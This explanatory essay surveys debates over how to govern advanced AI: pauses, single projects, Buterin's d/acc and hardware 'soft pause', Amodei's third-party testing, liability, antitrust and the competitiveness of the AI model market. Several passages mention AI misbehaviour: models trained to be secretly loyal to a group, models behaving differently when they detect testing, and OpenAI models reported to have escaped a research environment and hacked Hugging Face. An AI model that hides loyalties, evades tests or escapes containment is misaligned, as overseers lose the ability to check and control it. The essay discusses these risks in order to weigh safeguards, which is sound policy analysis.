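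Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI do not trust any project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, with anything like today's methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called only for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

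Scientists have agreed to halt their own research before. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. However, that moratorium lasted only months, and the scientists who followed it did not risk losing market share to rivals.

Many longtermists reject the ban and the single project. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that the lead is currently only a few months. He also sees some room for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

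### How long is it worth waiting?

*Astronomical Waste* implies that almost any delay that reduced the risk would be worthwhile. In two later models, the best policy is often much less cautious, partly because they count different lives and partly because they compare different choices.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In his simpler model, consumption grows by 10% for each year society uses AI, at a 1% annual risk of extinction. How long society should use it depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. If every doubling of income is worth the same, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), society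 should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start using AI in either case.

Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. With risk aversion of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to get growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1%, because money can improve a life only so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the limit with 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

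Jones then gives the future more weight. If AI delivers infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, this change lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, as a longtermist would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

Longtermism seems to favor an enormous gamble here because the model's only alternative to taking the risk now is never having the technology. If society could spend thirty years making AI safer and then get the same medicine, later generations would lose very little from the delay. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. So the 91% is a reason not to give up AI for good, which few longtermists want to do.

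Bostrom's 2026 paper allows for waiting, but it counts only people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the choice is now or never, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

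When safety work gradually lowers the risk, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is *m*₀ before launch (one in 40) and *m*₁ afterwards (one in 1,400). For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an optimal wait of 8.1 months. After that, more of the people alive today would die while waiting than the extra safety would save.

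The same formula can show how the best wait changes when future generations count. For a longtermist, the main danger of waiting is that something other than AI might wipe out humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year and falls to zero after a successful launch. Replacing the two death rates with those figures gives a best wait of about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. If the other dangers amount to only 0.01% a year, the best wait is about 51 years. If there are no other dangers, it is worth waiting for as long as safety keeps improving, which is close to the 2003 result.

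People who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree on whether to wait months or decades, depending on whose lives they count. But even in the longtermist version, it isn't best to wait for perfect safety. Binder (2021) weighed AI risk against other dangers in a similar way in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

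Bostrom has not clearly changed his mind since *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which already said that someone who cares mainly about existing people must balance speed against safety. The 2026 paper leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström still found that paper alarming. In *full speed ahead*, he treats it as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

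Some accelerationists defend giving less weight to future generations. In a comment on Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Matthew Barnett wrote that unborn people are "merely potential", since their existence depends on our choices, and that he gives most weight to people alive today or soon to be born. Most people's values probably lie between his and the values in *Astronomical Waste*. They would not give up their parents' lives for a slightly better chance of settling the galaxy, but they want their grandchildren to have a world to live in.

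Bostrom's case for developing AI quickly also gives some support to a rule that binds all developers. He expects safety work to progress fastest once developers have a finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. A developer whose rivals are three months behind would lose its lead if it paused for a year and they did not.

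### Could the controller become a tyrant?

Accelerationists object that nobody could correct a single controller of advanced AI. This should trouble longtermists in particular, because a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. If a single project cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but added a 6% risk of a permanent dictatorship 90% as bad as extinction, it would make the long-run future worse in expectation. The added risk would be as bad as 5.4 percentage points of extinction risk, more than the 5 points the project removed.

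AI could make it easier than ever to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), point out that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check. The head of a state or company might have AI systems built to obey only them. Someone might train a model to stay secretly loyal to a particular person or group even after others began to rely on it. Or a small group might get sole use of models far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

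A single project makes the last of these much more likely, since nobody outside it would have comparable systems. Competition protects against it only as long as no company pulls far ahead of its rivals and the government.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, letting independent experts inspect them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful systems so that they can check each other. In a single international project, different countries could also control the computers, the model weights and the decision to release. But wider access creates more places from which a model could leak, which is the danger that led longtermists to favor central control. It is also doubtful that inspections can find hidden loyalties while models can often tell that they are being tested.

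A well-meaning controller might also keep a bad policy. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, as officials find a reason at each deadline to wait a little longer. Competition would probably prevent that, but a single body with wide discretion over timing might let it happen. An expiry date would help by making officials justify each extension. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite network, as a model for an AI project. Its members started with interim agreements in 1964 and negotiated permanent ones only after several years' experience.

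The danger differs between the proposed institutions. Enforcing a worldwide halt would need intrusive inspectors, and Bostrom fears it could push the world towards totalitarianism. But if the halt worked, nobody could use a superintelligence to seize power. A single project would need less surveillance to monitor its own staff than a halt would need to monitor the world. However, it would still have to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence, and its leaders would control the most powerful technology ever built. In 2024, Hadshar and colleagues at the research group Forethought tentatively concluded that Western countries should not merge their efforts into one project, mainly because doing so would concentrate power.

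Licensing several developers avoids the worst of this problem. The officials who judge a model do not own it, and if one developer abuses its position, others can use their own systems to oppose it. However, developers still race wherever their licences allow it, and one government's licences do not bind developers in other countries.

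## Positions that keep many developers but restrain them

Some proposals fall between open competition and a single project. They would let several companies build advanced AI but limit the harm that those companies or their customers can do. Vitalik Buterin would do this mainly by making the world harder to attack. Others would let developers compete on price and quality but hold them all to the same safety requirements.

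### Why Buterin fears both speed and control

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) came out a month after Andreessen's manifesto and accepts much of it. Buterin thinks that delaying technology usually does great harm. He points to life expectancy, which rose so steeply over the past century that even the world wars look like dips on a chart. But he doubts that pursuing profit leads to the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became much better because concern about the climate led companies and governments to fund research. He also thinks AI differs from most earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours and, at worst, kill everyone.

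Buterin also fears whoever might take charge of preventing this. Rulers of large empires could never watch everybody, so their opponents usually had somewhere to regroup. In 2023 OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin worried that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. He therefore distrusts plans such as MAGIC, the proposed international monopoly on advanced AI, which would give a few people "extreme and opaque power".

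Buterin ran nine small online polls on whether people would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that some people who worry about AI will oppose licensing if they think it leads to monopoly.

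He also does not expect many rival AI systems to keep each other in check for long. Ethereum's community worked to stop any one program from running most of its network, and the share of the largest, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%. He says this would not have happened without deliberate effort. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI poses an extra problem. If every developer's AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens.

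Suppose one developer's AI is 10% more capable than its rival's. If both improve by the same percentage each year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But AI that helps to build better AI may improve faster as it becomes more capable. If its percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, then by the time the rival's AI is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the leader's is eleven times as capable as the rival's, even though the rival is no further behind in time. A three-month lag, like that of the best open-weight models, could therefore become decisive later even if it is harmless now.

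Buterin would be dissatisfied even with a stable balance between superintelligent AIs, because he thinks people would become something like their pets. He prefers tools that extend human thinking, first software that lets a person and an AI revise work together, and later direct connections between brains and computers.

### Making dispersal safe

Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He would speed up technologies that defend people and spread power, and be cautious with the rest. He describes d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc.

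The idea depends on the balance between attack and defence. Switzerland can leave many decisions to its cantons partly because mountains make it hard to invade. On the Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy, much less free forms of government developed. Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), applied this to AI, arguing that if attack is easier than defence, dispersing powerful technology leads either to a constant risk of catastrophe or to a protector who takes control and never gives it up. On this view, accelerationists who want to disperse AI without improving defences may end up with the central power they fear.

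In response to his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom considered monitoring everyone in case somebody makes a plague. Buterin would instead make plagues spread less easily. Suppose a new virus would normally pass from each infected person to five others. If better ventilation and air filters cut transmission by 60%, the number falls to two. If masks and staying at home when ill cut the remaining transmission by 55%, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. Neither pair of measures would be enough alone, but together they would work regardless of who made the virus or which AI model helped.

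Buterin thinks a hostile AI would probably hack computers, create a pandemic or manipulate people, and he wants defences against all three. To protect computers, he favours secure hardware and software that is mathematically proven to be correct. Against manipulation, he likes Community Notes, the system on Twitter that adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree with each other rate the correction helpful.

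Many of these projects are public goods, and Buterin has designed several ways to fund them without a central planner choosing which ones get money. Defences may also arrive too late, since a developer can release a model in a day while fitting air filters in most of the world's buildings would take years. Some abilities also help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, whether that is the software's owner or a criminal.

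### Buterin's fallback measures

The objection Buterin found most persuasive came from people working on AI safety. They said d/acc would be a good plan if powerful AI were fifty years away, but that powerful AI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, governments would have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up defence.

Buterin replied with two measures, and liability is the milder one. He would start with users, because they decide what a model does. If users had to pay for the harm, they would want AI that keeps checking with them instead of pursuing goals by itself. But a user may be poor or anonymous, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that run models for others and the developers that build them. He suggests that the owner of equipment should pay if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe.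 This would give every data centre and biology laboratory a reason to improve its security, but it would put a heavy burden on a small clinic with old computers. Buterin warns against extending liability everywhere.

If liability were not enough, he would build a "soft pause" into industrial AI hardware. Each machine would contain a secure chip and keep running only if it received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down only one company's machines or exempt an army's. Windows Central quotes him as wanting the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, "to buy more time for humanity to prepare". If that computing power were tripling every year, a 90% cut would return it to its level of about two years earlier,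 and a 99% cut to its level of about four years earlier.

The soft pause is a form of central control because it would bind every developer, but it is unusually narrow. The three bodies could stop all developers but could not favour any of them. But any one body could cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 5% chance a year of refusing without good reason, the machines would wrongly stop in about one year in seven.

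One critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, according to Coinlive. Buterin agreed that it was daunting, but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. A government that wanted an exemption could also try to make chips without the switch. Even a perfectly enforced pause would only gain time, because Buterin expects a laptop to match today's supercomputers within about five years. He would use that time to build defences.

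### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos) debated this in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, an a16z crypto podcast episode from Andreessen's venture capital firm. The firm released it in March 2026 and reposted it in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*

Verdon and Buterin agreed that a monopoly on AI would be dangerous, and neither wanted to give up on powerful AI altogether, but they disagreed about how to prevent a monopoly. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Verdon thinks the best way is to accelerate technology broadly, while Buterin wants defensive, decentralised systems built for the purpose. The article says a weakness of Buterin's approach is that decentralised software does not change who owns the chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, which few organisations can afford. This is just as much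 a problem for Verdon's approach, since speeding up a process that only a few companies can pay for may make those companies more powerful.

They also disagreed about timing. According to Coinlive, Buterin said it would be safer for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) to arrive in eight years than in four. He said a four-year delay was worth it but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. Even if AI would prevent all deaths, a four-year delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about three percentage points. That is more than half the risk for someone who puts it at 5%, but only a tenth for someone who puts it at 30%.

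Buterin was unsure whether humanity could choose the eight-year path, which concedes an important point to Verdon. If nobody can slow AI down, debating the ideal speed has little practical use, and the only remaining debate is over which technologies to build.

### Amodei's tests before release

Buterin would rely on governments mainly for liability and emergencies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked them to do more. He had previously supported laws that only required developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, because he thought the risks were too unclear for stricter rules. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models could seriously threaten computer security.

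Amodei proposes requiring every model above a set amount of computing power to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, and automate AI research, as well as the risk that people lose control of it. He includes automated research because it could bring on the other dangers faster. The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk, but only on these four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

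His model is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. This kind of licensing is a form of central control, but it would leave developers free to choose their products, prices and customers. Developers would also have less reason to race, because the same rule would apply to all of them.

But a model, unlike an aircraft, might behave differently when it is being tested. Customers also connect models to tools that the testers never tried. The analogy supports testing frontier models before release, but gives little reason to expect the tests to work as well as they do for aircraft.

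Amodei and Buterin have much in common. Amodei writes that soon neither governments nor companies will be safe to trust fully with AI, and that people facing state action should have AI at least as capable as the AI the state uses against them. However, he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Buterin dislikes export controls because they assume one's own side is trustworthy, and he would rather limit everyone equally. Amodei's plan is probably easier to start, since members need no agreement with China. But a safety rule that covers only the coalition leaves the race with China in place.

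### Private regulators and insurers

Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private organisations do the testing. The private version is known as a regulatory market. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods meet them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators. Developers can switch regulators, so the regulators have a reason to find cheaper and less intrusive ways to meet the targets. Officials inspect the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

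Letting developers choose among private regulators partly answers Hayek's objection to planning, because officials need to know what outcome they want but not how to achieve it. Private regulators can also match the salaries that attract good engineers to AI companies. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

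The worst disasters are too rare for the government to identify and punish lenient regulators by their results. Suppose it accepts one serious accident per developer every 1,000 years. A regulator supervising five developers could then have one every 200 years on average and still meet the target. A regulator ten times too lenient would have one every 20 years on average, so it would probably go a decade without any. Officials would need quicker checks, such as giving regulators models with hidden dangerous abilities and counting how many each regulator finds.

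Insurers could provide some of the same restraint. In the earlier example, a developer could gain $10 million by skipping a month of tests, at a 3% risk of causing $1 billion of damage. If the law made it liable for all the damage and required enough insurance to cover that liability, an insurer would charge about $30 million to cover the early release and much less once the tests were done, so the developer would wait. But this works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If it charged everyone $15 million, skipping the tests would again be worth $10 million.

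No insurer could cover a disaster costing trillions of dollars. To get around this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose a kind of carelessness has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a one in 100 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same fault. If courts added $10 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer would expect to pay $100 million for the larger risk in advance. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, and any error in that estimate would make the damages too high or too low.

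Liability appeals to an unusually wide range of people. Buterin favours it because it adapts to new technology, and Sacks prefers it to an approval process. They disagree with stricter longtermists mainly over whether a smaller accident would always come before a catastrophic one.

### Permission to slow down together

Developers could also restrain themselves if they all did so at once. American antitrust law makes this risky, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Two companies that agreed to hold back better products could easily look like a cartel.

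Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and unsafe work, but the Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

The government could clear such an agreement in several ways. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, although this does not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act gives companies that join a government-approved agreement a stronger defence against antitrust claims, and medical suppliers used it during the Covid pandemic. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI safety.

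Sacks's charge that Anthropic and OpenAI want to form a cartel has some force. If both stopped releasing new models, each could keep selling its old ones without fear that the other would release a better one. Their willingness to pause would then be weak evidence that a pause was needed. A narrow clearance could reduce the problem if it covered only testing and the timing of training or release, so that the companies still competed on price. It would also expire after a few months unless officials renewed it.

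Clearance also doesn't force anyone to join, so a pause by the leaders alone could last only about three months before open-weight developers caught up. That may be enough time to fix a particular fault, but probably not to solve a difficult research problem.

### A moat for incumbents, or tests that come too late

Accelerationists see mandatory testing as a barrier that protects established companies from new rivals. Compulsory insurance could have the same effect, since a developer the size of Anthropic could get coverage for a $10 billion damages award and a startup could not. Open-weight developers have another worry, because Amodei wants the authorities to be able to reverse a release, and open-weight releases cannot be reversed.

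Amodei's threshold would exempt smaller developers, but thresholds go out of date. Because of SB 1047's $100 million threshold, Buterin did not think the bill threatened open-weight models in general, but he complained that it fitted the technology of the moment too closely. DeepSeek then trained its V3 model for a reported $6 million, and developers began spending more of their computing power on running models than on training them. A regulator could update the threshold every year, but that would give officials more discretion.

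Amodei himself offers some evidence for the accelerationists. He says that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, 95% of the effort was likely to go to requirements that hardly mattered, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a list much faster than Congress can. This is a good reason for laws to specify results and leave the methods to regulators, but it does not show that no rule would help.

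Stricter longtermists make the opposite complaint, that tests before release come too late. By then the developer has built the model, its staff may be using it, and spies may have stolen it. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a research environment, so a test before release would not have stopped them.

This objection is much stronger for some of Amodei's four risks than for others. Criminals who want help with a biological weapon generally need access to the model, so testing before release makes sense. But loss of control and automated AI research can begin inside the company. Tests for those risks would have to happen before the developer used the model internally, or even at stages during training. Amodei's security and reporting rules help a little, but they would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

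He accepts that his proposal may soon be too weak. If the most powerful systems come to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", he would support tougher measures, but he doesn't want to design them before the danger is clear. That is hard to reconcile with his complaint that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. Congress could address this by passing the tougher measures now and having them take effect only if tests found particular abilities.

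He also notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. This is a problem for everyone who wants many developers, because if d/acc cannot reverse that advantage in time, the models most useful for making weapons will need tight control no matter how competitive the rest of the market is.

### Where all these positions part

People who hold these views differ in their values, particularly on how much future generations count. But much of the dispute comes down to four questions on which evidence can help:

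- Does the market stay competitive? Accelerationists expect rivals to keep catching up with the leader. Buterin thinks a balance of power needs deliberate effort, and Amodei thinks the cost of computing power concentrates the industry with or without regulation.
- Who gains from AI? If competition passes most of the benefit to users, as Andreessen expects, slowing it down is expensive for ordinary people. If the gains go mainly to the owners of companies and chips, having many developers does much less to spread them.
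- What does competition do to safety? It may reward reliable products and let rivals defend against each other's mistakes, or it may punish whoever spends longest on tests. The case for a common rule is strongest if developers would like to be more careful but cannot afford to be.
- Would regulators do better? Amodei's proposal needs officials who can judge technical evidence quickly and resist the companies they oversee. A single project or a worldwide halt would ask far more of them, while liability leaves most of the work to courts and insurers.

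## Whether the market for AI models stays competitive

The accelerationist case depends on several developers staying close to the frontier. If one pulls far ahead, its customers have no comparable alternative and its rivals can do little to check its power.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) give a detailed economic analysis of whether the market for AI models will stay competitive. Their first draft, from September 2023, described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and the revised paper described fierce competition. Korinek and Vipra still thought the industry's costs would push it towards a few large companies.

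### How many developers the market can support

The high cost of training favours developers with many customers. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each unit of use costs $1 to serve. If the developer sells *q* units, its average cost per unit is

$1 + ($1 billion / *q*)

The break-even price is $11 per unit at sales of 100 million units and $2 at one billion, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's sales would have to charge more than five times as much.

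The price also affects how many developers survive. Suppose customers buy one billion units at $4 each. After the cost of serving them, $3 billion is left, which is enough to pay for training at three developers that split the market equally. If a price war cuts the price to $2 and sales stay the same, only $1 billion is left, enough for one developer. So a price war helps customers now but may leave them with fewer sellers later.

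Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. Google used about $130 million of computing power to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and three more years of growth at that rate would bring the computing cost of a frontier model to nearly $4 billion. The market would have to grow just as fast to support the same number of developers, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it would.

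So far, revenue has grown faster than training costs. The combined revenue of frontier developers other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in part of 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But growth may be slowing. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company, rose by only 1.65% in October, or about 22% at an annual rate. If training costs kept tripling each year while revenue grew by a fifth, the market would soon have room for fewer developers.

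Developers of general-purpose models also benefit from economies of scope, because they can spread the cost of one training run across sales to programmers, lawyers and travel agents. A developer that sold only to lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from them.

Newcomers also need chips, data and experienced researchers. Researchers want to work where there are plenty of chips, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Data has become harder to collect, partly because 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers by the time Korinek and Vipra wrote. That favours companies that own platforms, such as Google with YouTube. Developers can train on text that other models generate, but producing it takes computing power, which increases their need for chips.

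Search engines and social networks began with many rivals and ended with one or two winners. Korinek and Vipra see one important reason why AI might not end up the same way. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when someone else signs up. Developers do learn from their users' data, but it isn't the main source of progress. Habit is probably a bigger obstacle for rivals, since people tend to stay with the chatbot they know.

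### New entrants and market shares

New developers have kept entering the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 was among the top three models on a popular leaderboard. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open-weight model. But Musk and Amazon are both extremely rich, and Alibaba and Tencent have put money into Moonshot, which makes the leading Chinese open-weight model. The market is open to new developers, but only to the few that can spend billions of dollars.

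The market leader has also changed. At the end of 2023, 69% of spending on generative AI went to OpenAI or to Microsoft, whose AI products used OpenAI's models. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates how businesses now divide their spending on API access to language models, using a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures should be treated with some caution.

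| Developer | Share of API spending, 2025 | Share of API spending, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

On these figures, the market became much more concentrated in a year. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The score for business spending on AI models rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100, which is like going from three and a half equal-sized developers to two and a half.

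Rising training costs probably don't fully explain this, because revenue was growing even faster. Businesses seem to want the best model for difficult work and to be willing to pay for it, which makes the leader's position valuable but not very secure. Google lost more than half its share in a year despite its enormous resources. According to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), Anthropic led OpenAI by only 41% to 39% in Ramp's data for May, and OpenAI had gained ground by August. Begeek notes that businesses switch easily as models and prices change.

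The evidence on price competition is mixed. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra noted that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, roughly as they would under textbook price competition. But according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, in July 2026 Anthropic earned more than any competitor while charging more per token, the fragment of text by which developers bill. Customers may be paying for a better model. If Anthropic could still charge more after rivals had matched its quality, that would suggest market power.

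Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that OpenAI made another very large loss in the third quarter. Many digital platforms also lost money for years, until weaker rivals gave up and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. OpenAI's losses benefit its customers, but its investors presumably expect to recover the money.

### How much competition open-weight models provide

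Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. Earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

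Three months is an optimistic figure for how quickly open models catch up, because other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to what customers get, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

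American businesses use open models a good deal but spend little on them. Menlo estimates that these models' share of business tokens rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Their share of spending is smaller because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Open models can restrain prices even without winning many sales, because a customer who could get nearly the same result from an open model such as Kimi will not pay Anthropic or OpenAI much more.

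Chinese developers receive 89% of American businesses' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi gets 61% and DeepSeek 15%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American model, gets 7%. Menlo gives the example of Cursor, an American maker of programming tools that built on a Chinese open model. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Without the Chinese models, American customers would have much weaker alternatives. The supply of new Chinese models depends partly on US chip export rules.

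Moonshot's large share gives it less power than a closed developer with the same share would have. Any hosting company can offer Kimi, so Moonshot cannot raise the price of a model it has already released. But it could keep its next model closed, and the existing weights would soon fall behind.

### Chips, cloud and applications

The chip market is far less competitive. Wells Fargo estimated in early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which most developers use to train and run their models. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That profit was about 2.4 times the combined third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

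Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so it spent about $25 to produce every $100 of goods it sold. If a strong rival pushed the margin down to 50%, the same goods would sell for about $50. Training would become much cheaper, and the market could support more developers. A near-monopoly in chips therefore reduces competition in models even if Nvidia treats every developer fairly.

Nvidia's most serious challengers make chips for their own use. Google trains its models on its own processors, and Amazon and Microsoft have designed chips too. All three also rent computing power to developers, so a developer that moves away from Nvidia may become more dependent on a competitor.

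Cloud providers could refuse a rival developer computing power, charge it more or give it worse service. Korinek and Vipra also see benefits when one company owns several stages of production, because separate sellers would each add their own profit to the price. Their main example of the danger was Microsoft, which was OpenAI's investor and exclusive cloud provider while building competing models. That danger has since eased. In an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up even its right to match other companies' offers to supply OpenAI with computing power. Anthropic sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so no single cloud provider can cut it off from all its customers.

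Applications are much cheaper to create than models, but model developers have moved into the most profitable ones. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that businesses spent $34 billion on programming tools in 2026 and that two companies took 70% of it. A company like Cursor might buy models from Anthropic or OpenAI while competing with their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. It could use open-weight models to avoid depending on its competitors.

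### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies also got some say in the developers' decisions and access to confidential information. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for the developers to change cloud providers, and harder for others to get chips and engineers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

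British officials decided in March 2025 that they could not review the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. But a British inquiry into cloud computing found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the national market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It recommended a further investigation that could lead to special rules for both companies. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to apply its Digital Markets Act, which restricts dominant platforms, to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

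Authorities have also tried to stop large platforms from shutting out rival AI assistants. In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant. He let Google keep its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google's search engine. In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had broken competition law by excluding other companies' assistants from WhatsApp. These actions help developers reach customers, but they don't reduce the cost of training or Nvidia's margin.

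Companies can also absorb a competitor without formally buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a small developer, and paid $650 million to license its technology. In December 2025 Nvidia made a similar deal, reportedly for $20 billion, with Groq, which designs competing chips.

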